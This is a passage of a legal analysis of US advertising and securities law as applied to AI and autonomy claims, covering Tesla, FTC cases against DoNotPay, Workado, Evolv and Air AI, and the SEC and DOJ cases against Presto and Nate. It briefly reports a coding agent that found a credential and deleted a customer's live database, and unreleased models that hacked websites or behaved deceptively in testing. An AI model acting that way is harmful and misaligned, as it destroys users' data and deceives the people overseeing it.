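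Tesla also objected that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. Electrek reported that the judge also considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's claims, and that one of these, Tesla's own, found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. That is about twice the share that had counted against Firestone, although being partly confused is a weaker result than believing a tyre absolutely safe.

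At a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could (Claims Journal, 2024). This explanation fits the word, but it turns the name into a prediction, and a seller would need a different kind of evidence to support that. Apple's "available now" case suggests that buyers need to see such a distinction in the claim itself.

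Tesla had earlier raised two defences that did not depend on what buyers understood. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), the company argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. The delay does not make the names accurate, though it may seem unfair to Tesla. The free speech argument largely depends on whether the names were misleading, since the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising.

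The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV reduced the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that it would not suspend the licences. The DMV also accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which Tesla had already adopted for its more advanced system. Tesla still sued to reverse the decision and regain the right to use the old names. As of late February, the court had not set a date.

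California customers have had less success with a separate lawsuit. Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising and reaches buyers mainly through its website, social media, sales events and Elon Musk's Twitter account, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). In August 2025 a judge allowed groups of customers to sue together over a website statement that their cars had the hardware for full self-driving. A federal appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026 because the customers could not show that all of them had seen the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have since asked the full court to step in.

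Tesla has gone further in Europe than California required. In October 2026, it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Dutch regulators, who approved a more restricted version of the system in April, had said that a car with it "is not self-driving". The European name seems better because it describes what the product does, without a claim that "(Supervised)" then has to partly withdraw.

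The DMV decided the case under California law, so the decision does not bind the FTC, and Tesla is challenging it. But the reasoning applies easily to software. AWS called its agent an "autonomous on-call engineer", and Cognition calls Devin "the AI software engineer". These labels describe the job the product does and, in AWS's case, how much supervision it needs. A vendor that uses such a label should expect to have to support it like any other claim.

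### Do expert buyers change the reading?

Most agent vendors sell to businesses, and many of the buyers are engineers. Section 5 protects these buyers as well as households, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers. In 2008 a federal court in Illinois accepted this view when it refused to dismiss the FTC's case against IFC Credit, a finance company that held equipment leases signed by small firms and non-profit organisations.

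The buyer's expertise affects what an advertisement means, because the FTC reads it as the target audience would. This helps vendors in some ways, since a software manager knows that language models make mistakes and would probably not believe "never makes an error". Large customers can also run a trial, question the vendor's engineers and negotiate a contract, so a slogan on a web page may have little influence on their decision. Qualifying every phrase for the least informed reader would make advertisements to professionals longer without telling them anything new.

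But a claim can also need more proof when its audience is expert. Engineers routinely use "99.9%" to describe how much of the time a service is available, and it allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A layperson might read the same figure in an agent's advertisement as "almost always", while an engineer would expect a measurement with a defined period and method of counting failures. "Production" and "human in the loop" also have fairly precise meanings to engineers.

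The audience also includes people who are not experts. Replit's vibe-coding customers need not be engineers, and the person who approves a purchase may be a finance director. In Mon's account of the Microsoft case, NAD made no special allowance for experts, even though Copilot is partly a workplace product. On balance, vendors selling to professionals have more freedom to use loose praise but must be more careful with technical terms and numbers.

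### Can a disclaimer rescue a bold headline?

Vendors often put their warnings in documentation or contracts. Replit, for example, tells customers in its statement of shared responsibilities that approving sensitive actions is their job. There is a reasonable case for this, since a headline cannot contain every condition and a business can read a contract before signing it. The contract also sets who pays if something goes wrong, and the vendor may have set its price accordingly. A customer who agrees in the contract that it did not rely on any marketing may find it harder to sue later.

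However, a clause about reliance gives a vendor little protection against the FTC, because the FTC need not show that any buyer relied on the advertisement. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warned that people may read only the headline, and that accurate text further down may not correct a misleading one. It also said that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. By then the vendor has already had a sales meeting that might have gone to a more honest competitor.

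Disclosures work when they are close to the claim and consistent with it. NAD accepted Apple's notice under each future feature, and the FTC's order allowed Firestone to make safety claims if it mentioned the conditions of use beside them. A vendor could similarly limit its claim by writing, "Resolves common database incidents automatically; an engineer approves any deletion."

A disclosure cannot reverse the claim in a headline. If an advertisement promises "no human in the loop" but the contract requires a human to approve every risky action, the two contradict each other. Moving the disclosure closer to the headline would only make the contradiction easier to see, so the vendor would have to change the headline.

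### Every claim in the invented advertisement

The invented advertisement reads, "Our agent resolves 99.9% of production incidents safely, with no human in the loop." It contains no puffery. The first seven claims in the table follow fairly directly from its words. The other five are implied, and a vendor could dispute some of them, perhaps with a survey of software managers. The claim about harmless failures is the most debatable, because "safely" strictly describes only the incidents that the agent resolves, though a buyer in a hurry may well think it describes the agent.

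| Claim | Where it comes from | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds in at least 999 of every 1,000 incidents | "99.9%" | It fails more often than once in 1,000 |
| The figure covers all kinds of incident | "of production incidents", with no exceptions | The vendor left out incidents that the agent declined or passed to a person |
| The repairs last | "resolves" | The agent only diagnoses the fault, or the fault soon returns |
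| The agent achieves this on live systems | "production" | The figure comes from a test copy or a simulation |
| The repairs do no harm | "safely" | Some of them delete data, expose information or cause another outage |
| Nobody helps | "no human in the loop" | People approve, correct or finish some of the repairs |
| The product on sale can do this today | "Our agent resolves" | Only a future or specially prepared version reaches the figure |
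| Somebody has measured the success rate | A percentage with a decimal place; the court in Firestone thought that a percentage could imply scientific testing | The vendor guessed, or counted too few incidents |
| A typical customer will get similar results | No conditions stated | The figure comes from a few customers with unusually well-kept systems |
| Reliability, safety and autonomy hold at the same time | One sentence joins all three | The vendor measured success and safety with human approval switched on |
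| The remaining 0.1% of incidents end without serious damage | "safely", and no warning about failures | The failures include deleted databases |
| The buyer can do without an engineer on call | "no human in the loop" | Customers still need someone ready to take over |

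## What has the FTC done about claims for AI products?

The FTC has challenged AI companies over several claims like the dozen or so in the invented advertisement for an incident-response agent. Its cases have concerned an accuracy figure, promises of safety, and claims that software did a professional's job and that a voice agent needed no management. In September 2024 the agency announced five cases together as "Operation AI Comply". In the announcement, Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

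An FTC complaint gives the agency's own account of events. Most of these companies agreed to an order without admitting or denying the allegations, so no judge decided whether they were true. The complaints still show what evidence the agency looked for, and the orders show what it expects a company to have before advertising again.

### A "robot lawyer" that nobody compared with a lawyer

DoNotPay sold a subscription, at one point for $36 every two months, and advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". It said customers could sue anyone at the press of a button and get "ironclad" demand letters written for their own case. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC treated the label as a factual claim that the service worked like a human lawyer, by applying the relevant law to a customer's situation and avoiding complications such as a missed deadline for suing.

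DoNotPay had almost no evidence for this. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that it had not employed or hired lawyers to do so. Its website attributed a flattering comparison with human lawyers to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

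DoNotPay's service could be very crude. An assault victim who chose "Sue Now" gave the chatbot a short phrase describing what had happened. If the victim typed anything more, the chatbot replied with a message about account settings. The service then produced a half-page letter demanding money. A lawyer reading a few dozen of these letters would probably have found the problem in an afternoon, so DoNotPay could hardly have argued that testing was too expensive.

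The FTC also charged that some of DoNotPay's claims were false, including the claim that one feature would check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address. Because the agency charged that this claim was false, it did not need to discuss what evidence DoNotPay should have had for it.

The FTC's final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from claiming that a product performs like a professional unless it has adequate evidence. The order defines professional services broadly, and its examples include engineering and "computer services". It binds only DoNotPay, but it suggests how the agency might read a label such as "AI software engineer" or "on-call engineer". A vendor that used such a label alone would have a better defence than DoNotPay,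 which combined its label with specific promises about legal work.

DoNotPay's chief executive told California's bar in January 2022 that the company would no longer call its service the world's first robot lawyer, but the FTC found the phrase still in use in app stores in November 2023.

### An accuracy figure from the wrong test

Workado sold an "AI Content Detector", mainly to marketers and other writers who wanted to know whether a text would read as machine-written. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard chatbot.

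Workado took the figure from a test of a different task. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the model behind Workado's product for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published the model with their test results. Workado relied on those results and did not test the product on marketing copy or on text from the other chatbots it named.

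The students had also tested the model on non-academic writing, and it did much worse. In an April 2025 press release, the FTC gave the model's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, which simplifies the figures in its complaint. According to the complaint, the model caught 53.2% of AI-written, non-academic text, and its best overall accuracy on a mixture of human and AI-written text was 74.5%.

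If both figures come from the same test, and people wrote half of the texts, the model must have correctly identified about 96% of the human writing. It would then rarely have mislabelled human writing as AI-generated, but it would have missed nearly half of the machine-written text. Even if those assumptions are wrong, the accuracy Workado's customers got was well below 98.3%.

An agent's success rate can be similarly ambiguous. "Resolves 99.9% of incidents" could mean that the agent fixes 999 of every 1,000 incidents that occur, or that 999 of every 1,000 repairs it reports as successful actually worked. An agent that attempted only the easiest tenth of incidents could meet the second standard while fixing at most 10% of all incidents.

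The FTC's final order against Workado, issued in August 2025, is the most useful of its AI orders for anyone planning a test. Workado must have sufficiently recent evidence each time it makes or repeats a claim about detecting AI content. If the FTC applied the same terms to an agent vendor, a success rate measured in spring might not support an advertisement in autumn, because the vendor could have replaced the underlying model in between.

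Workado must also keep detailed records of its tests, including:

- the test procedures, and why it chose those methods and measures;
- the test data, and why they suit the way customers are likely to use the product;
- the steps it took to keep test material out of the training data, since a model can do well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones;
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results.

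Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testers. The FTC refused. It agreed that independent tests can support a claim but thought the order was already enough to address the conduct it had alleged. Workado can therefore test its own products, provided that qualified people do it objectively. The order did not require Workado to pay money, but the company had to email its subscribers to tell them the FTC had said its claims lacked proof.

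### "Zero" bias, "any" website and "all" weapons

The FTC has also challenged absolute claims. In December 2024, it alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC also considered the company's support inadequate for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the software.

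IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The same article reported that test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software, undermined the company's claims. The FTC's order, made final in January 2025, forbids IntelliVision to misrepresent its software's accuracy or how well it performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. Claiming "zero" bias was especially risky, because a single reliable test showing a difference between groups would refute it.

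accessiBe sold an automated tool for websites. The company advertised that its plug-in, accessWidget, could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a technical standard for making sites usable by disabled people. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that the plug-in did not do this, and that accessiBe had passed off sponsored reviews as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant unless it has evidence. Its claim resembles an agent vendor's, because the customer was buying freedom from work that a specialist would otherwise do.

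The case against Evolv is the most relevant to safety. Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons, and in late 2024 they were in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons, ignoring harmless objects, and cutting labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and it then had what the FTC called a "50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the harmless visitors set off an alarm. Evolv later warned that a more sensitive setting would still miss some knives and might require extra staff. A school could therefore reduce missed weapons or the number of guards, but apparently could not do both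 to the extent that Evolv had advertised.

The same trade-off is likely in an incident-response agent, which becomes safer but less autonomous if it has to ask an engineer before risky steps.

Evolv advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, as validation by a "fully independent" third party. The FTC charged this as a separate deception. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarised the allegations that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences.

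NBC Chicago reported that the 25-page public version of the report made the scanner look fairly good, while a 52-page version stayed private until the university released it by mistake. According to the longer version, the scanner detected most guns but only 58% of knives, and it missed two very small handguns. Anyone who read only the short version would have thought much better of the product than the company's own evidence justified.

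The business news site PYMNTS reported Evolv's reply that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology. That may be fair, since a scanner can be useful without finding every knife, but Evolv's advertising had not presented the scanner as one that missed some knives.

A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement with Evolv in December 2024. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv needs evidence for claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results, including any claim it makes through a product's name. The order also let certain schools cancel their contracts, but not schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, presumably because they had a better idea of what they were buying. Microsoft offers a trial of the same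 length for its operations agent, but the exclusion in Evolv's order only limited who could cancel and did not excuse the advertising.

### How much testing the orders require

The FTC's orders against DoNotPay, Evolv and Workado use almost the same standard, which is similar to the one in its older orders. Each company needs "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in light of everything else known about the question, so it cannot pick one favourable study and ignore the rest.

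None of the three orders specifies how many tests are enough or how large they must be. Doctors had a settled standard for testing painkillers, but nobody had one for comparing a chatbot with a lawyer. The companies must therefore decide for themselves what counts as a competent test, and may learn they were wrong only when the FTC objects.

DoNotPay and Workado must also keep any test, complaint or other evidence that contradicts a claim for five years after they last make the claim. Software is easy to test repeatedly, so a vendor could run an agent through the same set of incidents twenty times and advertise the best run. Under an order like theirs, the vendor would have to keep the results from the other nineteen runs.

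### Air AI: a voice agent sold as a replacement for staff

The FTC case closest to one against an agent vendor is its August 2025 lawsuit against Air AI, a company in Phoenix, Arizona. Air AI sold "conversational AI" that would make and answer phone calls in place of sales and customer service staff. Its customers were mainly small businesses and entrepreneurs, whom the FTC counts as consumers.

According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI claimed that its AI was autonomous and reliable and could replace workers. The company said the AI could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes with "perfect recall", "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications" and do "the entire job of a full time agent" without anyone training or managing it. In a sales video, it said that an average human representative took holidays,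 burned out and cost $115,000 to replace, while the AI worked 24 hours a day, needed "zero management" and "never fails to deliver consistent performance".

The FTC alleged that the voice agent was never available to some customers and that, when it was available, it often could not call businesses, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. Customers allegedly had to write out an answer to every question a caller might ask, which made the product nearly impossible to use and was hard to reconcile with a promise of zero management.

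One customer spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. He wanted the agent to answer questions about a few floor plans and arrange meetings with potential buyers. It read aloud parts of its script that were meant only as instructions, hung up moments after people answered, and had trouble recording basic details. When a caller asked something the customer had not scripted, it made up an answer. He decided he could not show it to the company.

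These failures would matter to anyone who bought the agent to replace staff, yet the FTC built most of its case on promises about money. Air AI sold an "Access Card", a bundle of business coaching and software, typically for $15,000 to $30,000. It also sold licences to resell the voice agent, which typically cost $25,000 to $100,000. It told buyers that they could earn the money back within months, and some contracts guaranteed a refund if a customer did not make at least double the price of the card within six months. The complaint has four counts:

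| Count | Law | Main allegations | Does it cover how well the product worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Air AI promised substantial earnings that many buyers never received | No |
| II | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Air AI guaranteed refunds and then failed to pay them | No |
| III | Telemarketing Sales Rule | Air AI misrepresented its services, refunds or likely earnings when it sold Access Cards | Yes, together with the other two subjects |
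| IV | Business Opportunity Rule | Air AI sold licences without the required disclosures, and misrepresented earnings and refunds | No |

Only Count III mentions product performance, in a sentence that also covers refunds and earnings. The FTC charged that Air AI's statements were misrepresentations but did not discuss what tests the company had or should have had. The case is good evidence that the agency takes claims such as "zero management" literally, but it does not show vendors how much testing would support such a claim.

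The FTC had practical reasons to focus on money. A contract and a customer's bank statement can prove that a company broke a refund guarantee, while proving that an agent performs badly may require technical experts. When a company breaks either of the two rules, the agency also has a way to seek compensation for customers that it lacks for many other deceptive claims.

Under the Business Opportunity Rule, a seller that makes an earnings claim must have written support for it and show that support to any potential buyer who asks. The seller must also state how many earlier buyers, and what percentage of them, earned at least the advertised amount. These disclosure duties are stricter than usual, but the rule doesn't cover ordinary claims about how well a product works. If a similar rule applied to AI agents, a vendor advertising a 99.9% success rate would have to tell buyers how many of its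 customers had achieved it.

In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with Air AI that included a judgment of $18 million. The proposed order would suspend all but $50,000 because the company and its owners could not pay. That is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the $19 million or so that the FTC estimated customers had lost. The order would also ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities, making false claims about any product, and making earnings claims without adequate evidence. It needed a judge's signature to take effect.

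The payment is small mostly because Air AI had run out of money. One of its owners told customers in August 2024 that the company was "completely out of cash", and it failed to defend at least three private lawsuits that year. A refund guarantee on an agent from a small start-up may be worth little by the time the buyer needs it.

Air AI was also an easy target. The FTC described a product that often could not do basic tasks and was sold with promises of enormous earnings. A more typical agent vendor has a product that works most of the time and advertises that it works nearly always. The Workado case is a better guide for that vendor because the FTC compared a specific percentage with the evidence behind it.

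### Rytr and the change of policy

The FTC changed leadership while these cases were under way, and its approach to AI changed in one important respect. Rytr, one of the companies in Operation AI Comply, sold a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews from very little information. The FTC alleged that the reviews contained made-up details, that some subscribers had produced hundreds or tens of thousands of them, and that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive people. The original order banned the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

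The commissioners approved the Rytr case by three votes to two. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted against it, but they joined the unanimous votes for the DoNotPay and Evolv cases. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In December 2025, following President Trump's AI Action Plan, the FTC set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the complaint had not adequately alleged a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

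The FTC objected to what Rytr's customers might do with the reviews its tool generated, but did not accuse Rytr of lying about its product. The cases against DoNotPay, Evolv and Workado concerned claims the companies made to their own customers, which is a much older kind of deception case. The Rytr decision is therefore unlikely to protect a vendor's advertising for incident-response agents.

The agency's record under Ferguson supports this view. In one week of August 2025, it made the Workado order final and sued Air AI. Christopher Mufarrige, its head of consumer protection, said in the announcement of the lawsuit that false promises "undermine legitimate business's adoption of AI". Honest vendors have some reason to agree, since a customer who has paid $30,000 for a voice agent that cannot record an email address may hesitate to buy another. Enforcement continued in August 2026 with final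 orders against Cox Media Group and Growth Cave, which sold online business training.

In December 2025 President Trump told the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. In July 2026 the agency proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy". That debate is mainly about a model's answers to users. Whatever the final statement says, an agent vendor would still need evidence for any success rate it advertises.

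### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of September 2026, the FTC said it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). The investigation had begun that summer, after several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing.

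On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over information before any lawsuit. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The contents of the demands are less certain because the details come from one unnamed source. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

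The investigation is relevant to advertising because it covers both incident records and marketing materials. The FTC could use them to compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew at the time. The FTC took a similar approach with Workado, but Workado's unfavourable results were already public. An AI developer's incident reports and internal tests may not be public, and the FTC could not easily learn about them without a formal demand.

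The demands do not mean the FTC has found that either company made a misleading claim or broke the law, and the agency can close an investigation without bringing charges. The incidents involved unreleased models, so a company could argue that they are weak evidence about the products it was advertising. The strength of that argument would depend on how similar the released and unreleased models were and on what the company had promised.

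This investigation is unusually public for an FTC inquiry into advertising. Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and remedy such incidents. He has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. That view goes further than the duty to substantiate, which applies only when a company makes a claim.

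### No trial and no production agent

DoNotPay, Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Workado and Air AI all settled, so no court decided in these cases how much evidence an AI performance claim needs or whether the FTC read the advertising correctly. Three other cases in Operation AI Comply began in federal court, but they concerned promises that AI-powered online shops would make their owners rich. Even a full trial in one of them would probably do little to clarify how to test an agent. It is unclear how many AI cases the FTC has taken to a contested final judgment.

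None of the six cases concerned an agent running a production system. Air AI's voice agent comes closest because it was supposed to take actions in other software, but the FTC alleged that it could not do its job. PocketOS had the opposite problem, because a coding agent was capable enough to find a credential and deleted the company's live database.

The FTC has not yet had to decide what a vendor must prove when its AI agent works well for months and then destroys a customer's data. The closest it has come to such a rare and serious failure is its case against Evolv, whose scanner missed a knife, but there the FTC also had evidence of frequent false alarms.

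## How have claims of automation fared under securities law?

A start-up that tells customers its software works without people will often tell investors the same thing, because a business that needs no extra staff for each new customer can grow cheaply. A false claim of this kind may be securities fraud, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues in civil cases and the Justice Department prosecutes as a crime. Two cases from 2025 are especially relevant to the phrase "no human in the loop". One concerned the drive-through ordering company Presto Automation, and the other concerned the founder of the shopping app Nate. Both depended on how many orders the software completed without human help, which the companies could count.

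The SEC's first AI-washing cases (those about false or unsupported statements about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do) were simpler. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that its AI could identify companies and trends that were about to succeed, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the SEC found that neither had the capabilities it advertised. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

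### Presto: 95% without help from the restaurant

Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes spoken orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), human workers entered every order in the first version built on Presto's own technology. The system turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who entered the order. The system then played a confirmation to the customer. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

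Presto nevertheless reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted an order as free of intervention if nobody at the restaurant had to step in, even if the workers abroad did, so a system in which those workers handled every order could score 100%.

Presto did not explain its definition of non-intervention, and an analyst who covered its shares took the rates to mean that no person was involved at all. The definition makes some sense for a restaurant, which buys the system so that its own staff can do other things and may not care who types the order. But investors had good reason to care about the workers abroad, since Presto had to hire, train and supervise them. Even under Presto's definition, the non-intervention rate for its own technology averaged 85%, and only certain restaurants reached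 95%, as the company disclosed in December 2023.

In October 2022, a Presto executive told colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers because the phrase implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023, another executive objected that the company was telling investors about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its statements only in late 2023, after it learned that the SEC was investigating.

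Presto had also not checked the data behind the 95% to 99% rates or made clear whose technology had produced them. The data came from another company, Hi Auto, whose technology ran Presto Voice at the restaurants concerned. In a footnote, the SEC wrote that Presto lacked "an adequate basis" for saying that these Hi Auto units eliminated human order-taking, because it did not know in detail what the technology could do or how much human help it needed. This is close to the FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis. Many agent vendors build on another company's model, and they could easily repeat that company's figures without checking or attributing them.

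Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no fine. The SEC said it had considered the company's finances, cooperation and corrections. It also faulted Presto for having no procedure for ensuring its filings were accurate, which meant nobody was formally responsible for a figure like 95%.

### Nate: "above 99%" against "essentially zero"

Nate promised that its app could buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Once the user chose an item, AI was supposed to pick the size, fill in the address and card details, and complete the purchase. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors between 2019 and 2022.

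In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger for Nate's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, or above 99% on the websites its target customers used most, according to the complaint by the SEC (2025). He said these figures covered only the automation, not problems such as declined cards and out-of-stock items. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, as Nate was finishing its next fundraising round, an employee messaged Saniger to confirm that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

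Saniger's qualifications would have been reasonable if the figures had been real. A declined card is not the software's fault, and a company may fairly report results for the websites its customers use. But his careful exclusions also made it sound as though someone had measured the rate.

Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger restricted access to it and told staff that the data was a trade secret. Prosecutors say that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told investors during their checks that the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases". Apparently nearly all of Nate's purchases were handled manually, so a vendor that makes an exception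 for "edge cases" should be able to say what share of its cases they represent.

Trying the app did not help investors find out whether people were completing the orders. An employee of one fund successfully bought something through it. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers standing by during demonstrations to ensure that test purchases succeeded, and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors so that workers could complete their later orders quickly. A customer testing an AI agent has the same difficulty, because hidden human help looks like good performance, and the customer would need the vendor's internal records to tell the difference.

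Nate did automate a significant share of purchases from autumn 2021, but it used "bots", simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. Saniger had earlier told investors that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. Claiming to automate purchases is therefore different from claiming to use AI. A claim of a high automation rate might have been true by then, but a buyer who thought the software understood websites would have expected it to handle unfamiliar ones, which the bots could not do.

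The same question of what to count arises when a vendor advertises an incident-response agent as having "no human in the loop." The vendor might mean only that no engineer at the customer's company has to act, while its own staff watch the agent and correct it. Customers would probably want to know about those staff, who would have access to their production systems and might not be available for every customer during a widespread outage. To advertise an automation rate honestly, a vendor should therefore state whose help and what kind of help it counts, and which tasks it leaves out.

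### Criminal cases and the fate of the Nate prosecution

The Justice Department charged Saniger with securities and wire fraud in April 2025, and each charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty that December, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. In June 2026 the criminal case and the SEC's civil case were both at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due in September, and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel call it the first case over AI disclosures to head towards trial rather than settlement.

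The Nate and Presto cases have similar facts but very different consequences. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* contrasts Presto's settlement, which involved no fine, with the criminal charges against Saniger less than three months later. The allegations against Saniger are worse in some ways, since they include staged demonstrations and the sale of $3 million of his own shares. Presto's executives also knew that people were doing the work, but the SEC charged the company only with negligence. A company's cooperation and ability to pay can affect the charge as much as what its managers knew, so another vendor may not be treated as leniently.

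An earlier criminal case involved Kubient, which sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. When Kubient first sold shares to the public, it claimed that KAI had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, although the SEC alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. But prosecutors described his crime as accounting fraud, so the case gives little guidance on how much evidence a company needs for such a figure.

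The most prominent criminal case of 2026 also concerned financial claims. On 17 April, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed charges accusing two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven business automation, of inventing "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged false statements as concerning the company's financial condition. If prosecutors can prove that the customers did not exist, they do not need to prove how well the software worked. The SEC's August settlement with the start-up GenesisAI likewise concerned projected revenue, the company's valuation and customer demand.

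### What securities law asks for instead of tests

The FTC can act against an advertiser that lacked adequate support for a claim, even if the claim was true and the advertiser believed it. A securities fraud case needs more:

1. Someone made a false statement, or a half-truth that left out a fact needed to keep the statement from misleading people.
2. The statement was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.
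3. The statement was connected to the sale or purchase of securities, such as shares.
4. The speaker had the required state of mind. Under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main anti-fraud law, this means intent or recklessness. Recklessness is roughly ignoring a danger of misleading people that was too obvious to miss.
5. If investors are suing, they must also show that they relied on the statement, directly or through the market price, and that the fraud caused their loss.

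None of these steps requires a company to hold test results before it speaks. But the SEC can more easily bring a case under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which cover the offer or sale of securities and require proof only of negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. It used one of these provisions against Presto. Most courts do not let private investors sue under Section 17(a), so investors usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

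Suppose the chief executive of a start-up tells investors that its agent resolves 99.9% of production incidents. She heard the figure from her sales team and sincerely believes it, but nobody has tested it. The table shows how she or her company would probably fare if they also used the figure in an advertisement.

| Situation | Securities fraud under Section 10(b) | SEC negligence charge | FTC charge that the advertisement lacked support |
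|---|---|---|---|
| The figure happens to be correct | Unlikely, unless she implied that someone had measured it | Unlikely, with the same exception | Likely to succeed |
| The figure is wrong, and she had no reason to doubt it | Unlikely | Possible, if a careful executive would have asked for the data | Likely to succeed |
| The figure is wrong, and she knew that nobody had measured it | Quite possible, as recklessness | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed |
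| The figure is wrong, and her engineers had told her so | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed | Likely to succeed |

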